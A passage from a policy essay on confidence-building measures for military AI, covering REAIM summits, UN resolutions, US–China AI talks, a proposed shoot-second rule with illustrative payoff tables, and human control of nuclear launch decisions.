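CBMs most directly address the danger of unclear intent. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, the country's leaders have to decide whether the shot was ordered, was a malfunction, or came from the system following its programming in a situation nobody had foreseen. Nonlethal actions can also cause trouble. Puscas points out that a drone that strays across a border by mistake during a crisis could do so. Software that sends supplies to the wrong unit probably would not, so the concern applies to a fairly small set of military uses of AI.

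Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that none of this is entirely new. Governments have always had imperfect control over their troops, and their rivals have had to guess whether a local commander was acting on orders. But Horowitz and Scharre argue that AI makes the problem worse, because machines may lack the flexibility that, as Puscas suggests, usually keeps clashes in disputed areas from turning into wars.

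However, the absence of a crew probably made restraint easier in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the strategists worry more about a machine that shoots first, and an incident in which the machine was shot down is little evidence of how a government would react to that.

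Experience since then has not settled the matter. Armed forces have used AI heavily in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but people decided to start those wars. To settle it, we would need to know how often AI has made a crisis more or less dangerous without a war following, and governments rarely publish that information.

### Information and the border clashes of 2020

The idea that sharing information lowers the risk assumes that a state has reliable information to share, and with AI it may not. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators of complex autonomous systems may not know what the systems will do in some situations. A navy could honestly tell its neighbours that its unmanned boats will not approach their ships and turn out to be wrong, which might damage trust more than saying nothing.

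States can also share information dishonestly. Puscas lists selective implementation, deception and changes of course when domestic politics shift as common problems with CBMs. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month. CBMs are meant to prevent unintended wars, and Russia intended this one, but its failure to answer shows that a state can ignore its commitments when others most need the information.

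The China–India border is the hardest case, because the two countries had already agreed on CBMs there. In June 2020 their soldiers fought at the border at night with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. Horowitz and Scharre concede that the measures did not prevent the conflict, but argue that they probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005.

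The reply is plausible, since a fight between large groups of soldiers who were willing to kill each other would almost certainly have been bloodier with guns. But the agreements may not fully explain why the soldiers didn't use guns, because two nuclear-armed states had other reasons to avoid a gun battle.

If the agreements did save lives, they did so by regulating conduct. Neither army needed secret information to follow them, and every soldier present could tell whether the other side was shooting. The case is therefore better evidence for rules of the road than for information sharing. For AI, it suggests starting with rules whose violation a rival would notice, such as a rule that keeps unmanned aircraft away from certain places.

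### Whether states that refuse treaties will accept CBMs

Persi Paoli and colleagues thought that "softer" tools had better short-term prospects than a treaty on military AI, although such tools are harder to verify and enforce. They cited the technology's civilian uses, the number of actors involved and the poor state of international politics. Puscas added that the lack of any obligation has sometimes encouraged states to take part.

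Horowitz and Scharre admitted that military dialogue, like arms control, is hardest when states need it most. It also had no obvious forum. The biological weapons treaty lets its members exchange information, but no treaty on military AI exists, so governments have had to talk on the margins of other meetings. Persi Paoli and colleagues still wanted them to keep talking, even in generalities, because the contacts are often more valuable than what is said. They suggested that middle powers and industry groups could bring the major military powers together.

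Recent events support the case for talks between two rivals. On 20 November 2026, as the Geneva conference was failing to agree on treaty negotiations, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two presidents had discussed AI in Washington in September. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) reports that this summit prioritized a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for technical talks.

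These steps are still limited. The agreement on human involvement is known from one official's description, and an "AI incident" need not be military. But the steps are closer to what happened in 1963 than anything done at the UN has been. Nine months earlier, both governments had refused to sign a non-binding text at a summit in Spain. Rivals may find it easier to make a promise to each other than to join a declaration drafted by other countries.

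### UNIDIR's conditions for success

Persi Paoli and colleagues borrowed a list of eleven characteristics of successful CBMs from the OSCE and thought it applied to AI as well:

1. **Reciprocal:** each side answers the other's step with a similar one, though not necessarily at once.
2. **Incremental:** states begin with small measures and use the trust these create to attempt harder ones.
3. **Long-term:** states stay committed, because confidence takes time to build.
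4. **Predictable:** everyone knows what the measure involves, and it encourages predictable behaviour.
5. **Transparent:** its purpose and workings are unambiguous.
6. **Reliable:** nobody uses it as a political manoeuvre.
7. **Consistent:** its audience, topic and message do not keep changing.
8. **Verifiable:** states can check compliance, above all where they expect reciprocity.
9. **Locally owned:** the people it concerns are committed to it.
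10. **Broad:** governments involve the rest of society.
11. **Well connected:** good channels of communication let people clear up misunderstandings quickly.

The list is more useful for designing a measure than for predicting whether it will work. Several items, such as reliability, partly describe success, and we can observe them only afterwards. The list also does not rank the items, although some surely matter more than others.

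Verification is the hardest condition for AI to meet, for the same reasons it is hard in arms control. A CBM can work with weaker verification than a weapons ban needs, because a state that has kept its weapons loses less if its rival cheats. The advice to move slowly is also somewhat at odds with how quickly the technology changes. If two navies built up confidence over five years, it might not extend to a new generation of software that behaves differently.

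### The objection that soft measures displace binding ones

Supporters of a treaty feared that governments would adopt a code of conduct or a declaration, say they had dealt with the problem, and lose interest in binding rules. Diplomats' time is also limited. A small foreign ministry with one disarmament expert cannot send that person to both a summit on responsible AI and treaty talks in the same week.

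Horowitz and Scharre accepted part of this, agreeing that a general code of conduct might undercut momentum towards broader cooperation. They also feared that a dispute over details could sink the negotiations or lead countries to start rival ones, as arguably happened with cyberspace. Their last concern, almost the opposite of the campaigners', was that a state that held back because it trusted the code could be exposed if others cheated. They thought democracies would run more of this risk because they are more likely to keep their agreements. They therefore leaned towards an informal code that would not yet restrict anyone's capabilities but could lead to something more.

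States proposed non-binding texts within the CCW more than once. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration affirming that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force, with a code of conduct as a possible next step. They meant it as a compromise between a treaty and no agreement. In December 2021, shortly before that year's review conference, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct while rejecting a treaty. Campaigners considered both proposals inadequate.

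The members adopted neither text, so neither can have replaced a treaty. The proposals could still have done harm indirectly, by giving a government that opposed binding rules something constructive to cite. This fits the American record fairly well, since the United States proposed non-binding texts in 2021, 2022 and 2026 and resisted a treaty each time.

It does not fit the French and German record. By October 2026 both countries had joined the call for a strict mandate to negotiate, so their earlier proposal had not tied them to a soft approach. Blanchard and Goussac likewise found from interviews with state representatives that national positions were more nuanced than the public debate, in which the only choice falsely appears to be whether to negotiate a treaty. A soft proposal seems to be better evidence of what a government already wants than of what it will accept later.

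### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

From 2023, most work on soft measures moved outside the CCW and covered military AI in general. The Netherlands, with South Korea as its partner, started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States presented its own text at the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, as *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) records in the *American Journal of International Law*.

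The Political Declaration lists practices for states to follow at home. Among other things, endorsing states should review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train users, test the systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out. More than 50 states eventually joined, but China and Russia did not.

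Endorsing states met in March 2024 and formed working groups to implement the declaration. The American government then changed, and by July 2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration despite considerable support from like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Puscas had warned that a change in domestic politics might lead to such a change of course. The suspension left the declaration without its main sponsor.

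The table shows where the three largest military powers stood on the main texts.

| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Sponsored, later suspended its work | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
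| General Assembly resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against | Against | For | Against |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |

The number of states signing the A Coruña declaration rose slowly. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day. Three weeks later 40 had signed, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. It includes three nuclear-armed states, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, but not India or Israel.

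*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, links the drop in support to the summit's postponement from 2025 and to worsening US relations with both China and Europe. The summit text is undemanding, affirming human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraging clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Its most direct CBM is a provision on sharing information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets each state decide how much to reveal.

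The text omits three of the five core recommendations made by an expert commission attached to the summits: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help states that lack their own. The permanent forum would have been the most useful for building confidence, because the summits happen irregularly. Kenya has since offered to host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

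### The General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on the subject in 2024, with American support. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI in 2025.

The second resolution, in December 2025, did little more than arrange three days of discussion. The United States nevertheless voted against it, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States argued the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance. States were more deeply divided over a separate resolution on keeping human control over nuclear command systems.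 The United Nations recorded 118 votes for it, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, including the three that later signed in A Coruña.

The discussions, held in Geneva in June 2026, were the first UN gathering on military AI in general (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States stayed away. China supported a new UN process. Russia called the REAIM summits "destructive" but did not object to a dialogue, as long as it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new process, many favoured a working group open to every UN member, and CBMs were among the topics they suggested for it.

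Just Security argues that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to take part, because they could then block anything they disliked. The rule would reproduce the main weakness of the CCW, but it would harm CBMs less than it would harm a treaty, because states that want to exchange information or set up contact points can do so among themselves, whatever the group decides.

### What changed in practice

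None of these texts provides for inspections or requires a state to report what it has done. It is hard to name a weapon or targeting program that any government withdrew or delayed because of them. Meanwhile, as ECDPM puts it, military AI has gone from "experimental capability to operational reality".

Some effects may be less visible. Horowitz and Scharre argued that official principles help people inside a defence ministry who want more testing, because they can cite a document that their leaders have approved. Publishing a national policy also gives other states some information, and more governments have published one since 2019. But the states most likely to face each other in a crisis, such as the United States and China or India and Pakistan, have rarely signed the same text. A promise to test systems properly does little to prevent an unintended war if it is made between states that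 are unlikely to fight each other, such as Denmark and Portugal.

### The building-block view

Defenders of soft measures answer that binding rules often begin as voluntary ones. European states moved from giving notice of exercises in 1975 to accepting inspections in 1986. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on outer space in 1963, and most of its principles were in a treaty four years later. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that technical standards companies once adopted voluntarily have become legal requirements in some countries.

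On this view, a non-binding text helps even if no one complies with it at first. Officials get to know their counterparts, states agree on common terms, and a government that has publicly endorsed a practice finds it a little harder to oppose a rule requiring it. Small states without AI programmes also learn what to ask for.

The past three years give this view some support. Seven states proposed a new CCW protocol in November 2026. Four of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, had endorsed the A Coruña text, so the soft commitment clearly did not satisfy them. Support for binding rules also did not fade while the summits were going on. The yearly resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee received 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, and 163 in 2026. If soft measures were displacing a treaty, we would expect these numbers to fall.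 The votes do not show that the summits caused the increase, since the 2026 resolution had a different text and the war news alone might explain it.

The danger that a non-binding text will displace a binding one is greater when both compete for the same mandate. The expert group in Geneva has ten days of meetings a year to produce one instrument, so work on the non-binding document that the United States wants would leave less time for a protocol. A summit in Nairobi takes up much less of the group's time.

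Some CBMs also don't lead to stronger measures. The Hague Code of Conduct on missiles, for example, dates from 2002 and is still voluntary. Puscas, following Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, notes that states can build on earlier CBMs only if those create trust. A declaration that the United States sponsored and then suspended probably creates very little. Even in the European example, new leadership may have mattered as much as eleven years of practice in giving notice, because the Soviet Union accepted inspections a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

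## The measures proposed for military AI, one by one

Most of the specific proposals come from a 2021 CNAS paper by Horowitz and Scharre. They offered the ideas for further study, without recommending any of them, and listed drawbacks as well as benefits. Some measures would require almost nothing of armed forces and probably change little. Others might prevent a war, but armed forces would have to accept rules on where their machines go, how the machines behave or what they carry.

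### Talks between experts and between armed forces

Track II dialogues, in which academics from rival countries discuss military AI without representing their governments, were already under way in 2021. The participants cannot commit a state to anything, so the talks cannot settle anything, but a participant who misleads the others also does little harm. Horowitz and Scharre thought the talks were still useful because participants come to trust each other and some may later join their governments.

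The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one, two governments can use the same phrase for very different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

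Direct talks between armed forces could do more. If a navy planned to send an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, its officers could tell their counterparts what to expect and answer their questions. Horowitz and Scharre thought private talks had advantages over public statements because officers feel less pressure to look tough and can keep talking until they understand each other. The drawback is that each side reveals something about its forces. A government could also give false assurances, and these would matter more than an academic's because the other side might rely on them.

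In May 2026, after Trump visited China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the US and Chinese governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out export controls on chips, which the two countries could easily have argued about instead.

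Within a week both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The AI channel is not specifically military, and China's brief statement gave few details about the memorandum, so it is unclear which arrangement an officer would use to report that a drone had malfunctioned.

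A more basic worry is that nobody might answer the call. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. The experts in the dialogue were imagining incidents in which a government has only minutes to respond.

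Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they need the line in an emergency. Regular contact would probably help, but officers would still need permission from above. Leaders could partly solve this by authorising officers in advance to send a few standard messages, such as "this vessel is not under our control".

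### Openness about testing, common standards and shared research

Horowitz and Scharre suggested several ways to ease the pressure on armed forces to cut testing short. Leaders could publicly stress that military AI needs thorough testing. Governments could publish how their testing works without revealing anything about particular weapons, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its own reviews secret. States could agree on common test standards, perhaps based on those that companies use for civilian AI. Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, as American and Soviet space scientists did for the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975.

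These measures place little burden on states in peacetime. Testing takes time, but it also produces weapons that work. The burden grows in a war, when a delay can leave soldiers without equipment they need. A government can easily cheat by praising testing in public and skipping it in private, because outsiders cannot check. Horowitz and Scharre thought such cheating would do little harm to states that kept their word, because those states would still have more reliable weapons.

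The measures create a harder problem if they succeed, because a rival that learns to test its weapons properly will have fewer accidents but will also have more effective weapons in a deliberate war. Horowitz and Scharre did not settle which danger is greater.

Whether a government should share test methods with a rival depends partly on which kind of war it fears more. Suppose sharing lowers the chance of an accidental war by *a*, and such a war would do the country damage *L*. Suppose also that the chance of a deliberate war is *w*, and that the rival's improved weapons would do extra damage *D* in that war. Sharing is worthwhile if *a* × *L* is greater than *w* × *D*. If *L* is ten times *D* and *w* is 5%, sharing must lower the chance of an accidental war by more than half a percentage point, and nobody knows whether it would.

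Governments can limit the danger by describing their procedures and keeping technical methods secret, although a rival would then learn less about avoiding accidents. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, returns to the problem after two years as a Pentagon official. He suggests starting with techniques that improve safety without improving performance. He compares them to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation but do not make it more powerful. Horowitz concedes that the AI equivalent is unclear. Targeting software may not have one, because a test that stops a drone from mistaking buses for tanks also makes it better at hitting tanks.

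Public support for testing has advanced the furthest of these ideas. The Political Declaration of 2023 includes a promise to test military AI but sets no common standard.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The most ambitious proposal after the nuclear ones is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Horowitz and Scharre modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after five years of negotiation. Their warships had been following each other closely, and the crews sometimes harassed each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

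The 1972 agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, but did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail. It gave captains agreed ways of telling each other what they were doing, including when submarines were nearby, and the two navies met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Horowitz and Scharre wrote of its perceived success in reducing the risk of accidental escalation. Horowitz has since written, more cautiously, that the agreement reduced the risk "albeit mildly".

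An older precedent is prize law, which European states developed mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries. A captain at sea could not ask for instructions, so the law set out in advance which ships he could attack, how much force he could use, what he could seize and how he had to treat the crew. An autonomous vessel that loses its radio link cannot ask for instructions either, but it also lacks the judgement a captain could use in cases the rules did not cover.

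A modern agreement would set out how states' autonomous ships and aircraft should behave around those of other countries. It could also require states to give notice before sending such systems into disputed areas, and provide for consultations or a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre wanted the agreement in writing so that everyone would know what to expect, but they did not think it had to be legally binding.

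The main attraction is that states could check compliance by watching what a boat does, without inspecting its software. If an autonomous boat must stay 500 metres from other ships, any crew with radar can tell whether it does. This works only if states write rules about behaviour that others can see. A rule requiring an operator to supervise the boat at all times would be much harder to check.

Even good rules would give less reassurance than the 1972 rules did. A navy can change the behaviour of all its uncrewed boats with one update, so a year of good conduct is weaker evidence of how they will behave tomorrow than it would be for a human crew. The rules would work best in peacetime, as Horowitz notes, because in a war each side has more to gain from surprise.

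### The "shoot-second" rule

Horowitz and Scharre looked for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. The law of war already contains some such rules. If an army refuses to take prisoners, its enemies have no reason to surrender and will fight to the end. If soldiers pretend to surrender and then attack, the other side will stop accepting surrenders.

They suggested a similar rule for autonomous systems, a "shoot-second posture", under which a machine never fires unless someone has fired at it. If every state adopted the rule, no autonomous system would start a fight. A government could announce this posture without a treaty. The statement "If you fire at our autonomous ship, it will fire back" is both a promise and a threat. Horowitz and Scharre compared such an announcement to telling other drivers which side of the road you will use.

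Whether states would follow the rule depends on what they gain by breaking it. For example, two uncrewed patrol vessels, one from navy A and one from navy B, might meet in disputed waters. Each navy has already programmed its vessel either to hold fire unless attacked or to fire first. The tables show how good each outcome is for each navy, using numbers invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better.

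*Illustration 1: firing first gains little, because the other vessel survives long enough to fire back.*

| | B holds fire | B fires first |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| A fires first | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B holds fire, A does best by holding fire too, since 3 is better than 2. But if B fires first, A is better off firing first as well. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If B holds fire with probability *p*, holding fire is worth 3*p* to A on average, and firing first is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding fire is better whenever *p* is greater than one half.

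A confidence-building measure can help a great deal here, because neither navy wants to break the rule and each will keep it if it believes the other probably will. Announcements, advance notice and a record of good behaviour can all strengthen that belief.

*Illustration 2: firing first sinks the other vessel before it can reply.*

| | B holds fire | B fires first |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
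| A fires first | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Only the payoff for a successful first shot has changed, from 2 to 4. Firing first is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than holding fire. A should fire first no matter how much it trusts B, and so should B, although both would be better off if both held fire. Submarine commanders in the First World War had a similar problem, because obeying the rules meant surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

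The rule might survive even then if the vessels expect to meet again. Suppose that each encounter has a probability *d* of being followed by another, and that a navy never holds fire again once the other has broken the rule. If both navies always hold fire, each can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). A navy that fires first gets 4 once and then 1 in every later encounter, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding fire is better if *d* is greater than one third. This may partly explain why such rules last longer in peacetime, when both navies expect to meet many times, than in a war that each hopes to win soon.

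The calculation assumes that everyone knows who fired first, but with real vessels they may not. If faulty software on one vessel mistakes a flare for a missile, the vessel will fire on an opponent that never fired, and both navies may sincerely believe that the other broke the rule. Each could show its recordings, but the other would suspect that someone had edited them. Regular consultations are therefore essential to the proposal, since they give a navy some chance of persuading the other that a shot was a mistake.

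The rule also doesn't cover hostile acts other than shooting. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea without firing at it. A vessel that may fire only after being fired on is easy to ram, jam or tow away, so states would have to decide which of these acts it may resist, and how. Every exception would make the rule harder to follow and to check.

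### What the US–China agreements suggest

The United States and China already have agreements of this general kind, one on maritime consultations signed in 1998 and another on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air signed in 2014. Dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft continued. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged this but were mildly encouraged that the agreements existed. They also cited Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who had called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as an example.

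Continued incidents are evidence that signing rules is not enough when one side thinks it gains from breaking them. They do not prove that the agreements failed, since there might have been more incidents, or worse ones, without the agreements. China objects to American patrols near its coast and uses close passes to discourage them. Because these passes are deliberate, an agreement meant to prevent misunderstandings does little to stop them. Autonomous vessels could make them more tempting, since a navy could blame an aggressive manoeuvre on the software.

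States have not adopted an autonomous incidents agreement. In 2026 Horowitz still presents one as a possibility that could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. He now puts more weight on sharing information about where armed forces have deployed autonomous systems, partly because it is so hard to convince a rival that a machine's action was an accident. The military memorandum that the two governments promised in September 2026 would be an obvious place for such a provision.

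### Marking autonomous systems

Other crews could interpret a vessel's behaviour more easily if they knew whether a person was controlling it. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that armed forces mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals. Pilots similarly tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. Alternatively, states could agree that a given type of craft always behaves in a certain way, just as only some types of aircraft can carry nuclear weapons.

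An aircraft can credibly signal that it is armed by showing the missiles under its wings, but a light marking a vehicle as autonomous doesn't prove that it is, because anyone can switch one on. A navy might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to keep opponents at a distance, or hide another boat's autonomy to make it look less threatening. Horowitz and Scharre thought marking would work only if states had strong reasons to tell the truth and few reasons to lie.

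Honest marking could also mislead. Many systems have several modes, and "level of autonomy" is a vague idea even to engineers. Operators have caused accidents because they misunderstood how much their own system was doing by itself, and a foreign crew looking at a coloured light would know far less. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal. It might be better to mark a vessel's intended behaviour than its autonomy, for example to signal that it will not fire first. Opponents would then know what the mark meant, though they would still have to take it on trust.

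Horowitz's reassessment of 2026 does not take up the idea.

### Off-limits areas

States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of places where a mistake would be especially dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner flight paths, disputed areas, and other countries' exclusive economic zones.

Airliner routes should be the easiest to agree on, since nobody has a territorial claim to defend there. Agreement is harder in disputed areas, although the measure would help most there. A government that keeps its drones out of waters it claims may appear to be giving up the claim, and the United States would worry about its freedom of navigation. Horowitz and Scharre therefore thought the measure would work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart. The China–India border meets both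 conditions better than most of the South China Sea.

Observers can easily see that a drone has entered a forbidden area, but they cannot easily tell whether it was autonomous. A government that broke the rule could claim that a pilot was steering it remotely. States could close this loophole by banning all uncrewed craft from the area, but they would then lose the ordinary surveillance drones that many of them use to watch borders, and which may make a surprise attack less likely.

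### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed states could promise that a person will make every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built something close to one, called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. In most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, the system would detect signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order.

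The argument for the promise is that it would prevent a malfunction from starting a nuclear war by itself. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong. If the response had been automated, nobody would have been there to make that judgment.

There is also a serious argument against ruling out dead hands. A government may fear that a sudden attack could kill its leaders and prevent any retaliation. If it has an automated system, it can wait when a warning is unclear, because an attacker would face retaliation anyway. Without one, its leaders may feel they have to launch before they are sure, or even strike first in a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre accepted that ruling out these systems might make such first strikes more likely.

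Which risk is greater depends on the country. A state with submarines that an enemy cannot find does not need automated retaliation, so it gives up almost nothing by making the promise. Horowitz's central argument in his 2026 article is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Autocrats may also be drawn to automation because they doubt that their officers would obey an order to launch. The states most willing to make the promise are therefore probably those already least likely to automate retaliation.

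States could easily hide cheating, but Horowitz and Scharre expected most to sign only if they already intended to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, so cheating would not be especially harmful. A secret dead hand would also lose much of its value because it could not deter enemies who didn't know it existed.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, made a similar proposal in its final report of March 2021. It wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also recommended talks with both countries on how AI could affect a crisis, international standards of practice for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons, and research on ways to verify future agreements. The commission opposed a global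 ban on autonomous weapons and favoured several of the measures Horowitz and Scharre had described, partly as an alternative to a treaty.

Governments have since acted on the nuclear recommendation more than on any other. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control such decisions, in a short statement that did not provide for verification. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by AsiaOne, considers the statement an important point of agreement but notes that both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

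Trump and Xi went further than Biden and Xi in one respect when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent's account, reported by Lawder and Chiacu, covers all "major military actions", nuclear or not. But the standard appears to be weaker. Biden and Xi spoke of human control, while Bessent said that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved", a condition an officer would meet by approving a computer's plan after ten seconds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

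The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They could use the plan to define these terms. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders announced agreements on nuclear risks, though a general agreement of this kind need not restrict AI.

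### What a promise about launch leaves out

A state can keep the promise and still let AI run the early-warning system that alerts its leaders to an attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks. The person who decides may also trust the system too much. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

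Horowitz argues that this danger changes over time. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and stop checking its work. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do. He thinks AI is most dangerous to nuclear stability in the early period of overconfidence, but too much distrust is also harmful. Good warning software could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think, which they would lose if they ignored it.

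This account is plausible, but Horowitz himself says there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces, and not every technology goes through such a cycle. The account also assumes that the technology stays the same long enough for users to learn its limits, which may not happen if engineers replace the software every few months. It does support training warning officers on how their systems fail, a practical measure that requires no agreement with a rival.

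### A ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that states agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other craft that can return to base. Missiles have never had crews, but the submarines and aircraft that launch them always have, and those crews can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the communications.

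As far as was known in 2021, no state had an uncrewed platform that carried nuclear weapons, so a ban looked easier than one on weapons already in service. Since states would only be giving up something they did not have, they could reverse the decision later if they came to consider the technology safe. American officers had also spoken against such platforms. General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's nuclear forces, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the new B-21 bomber because it would carry nuclear weapons.

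An uncrewed submarine, with no people to feed, could stay hidden for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuels in the air could fly for weeks. Horowitz notes that this could help a country with few nuclear weapons feel sure it could retaliate, which might make it less likely to strike first in a crisis. The same argument favours a dead hand, and in both cases it is strongest for vulnerable states.

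Russia is the difficult case because its officials have discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and it has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz describes Poseidon as more a torpedo than a platform. If that is right, the ban would not cover it, because the proposal exempts weapons that travel only one way. Yet a weapon that waits for years without a crew poses most of the dangers the ban is supposed to prevent. States could fix this by limiting how long a nuclear weapon may operate without people nearby, but Russia would then have to give up a weapon it has already invested in.

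A large uncrewed submarine would be harder to hide than a few lines of code. A bomber that could fly with or without a crew would be more difficult to check, since an observer on the ground cannot tell whether anyone is aboard. The ban remains a proposal.

### From weapons to foundation models

Horowitz and Scharre wrote before governments had paid much attention to foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for these models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list what the participants proposed:

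- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
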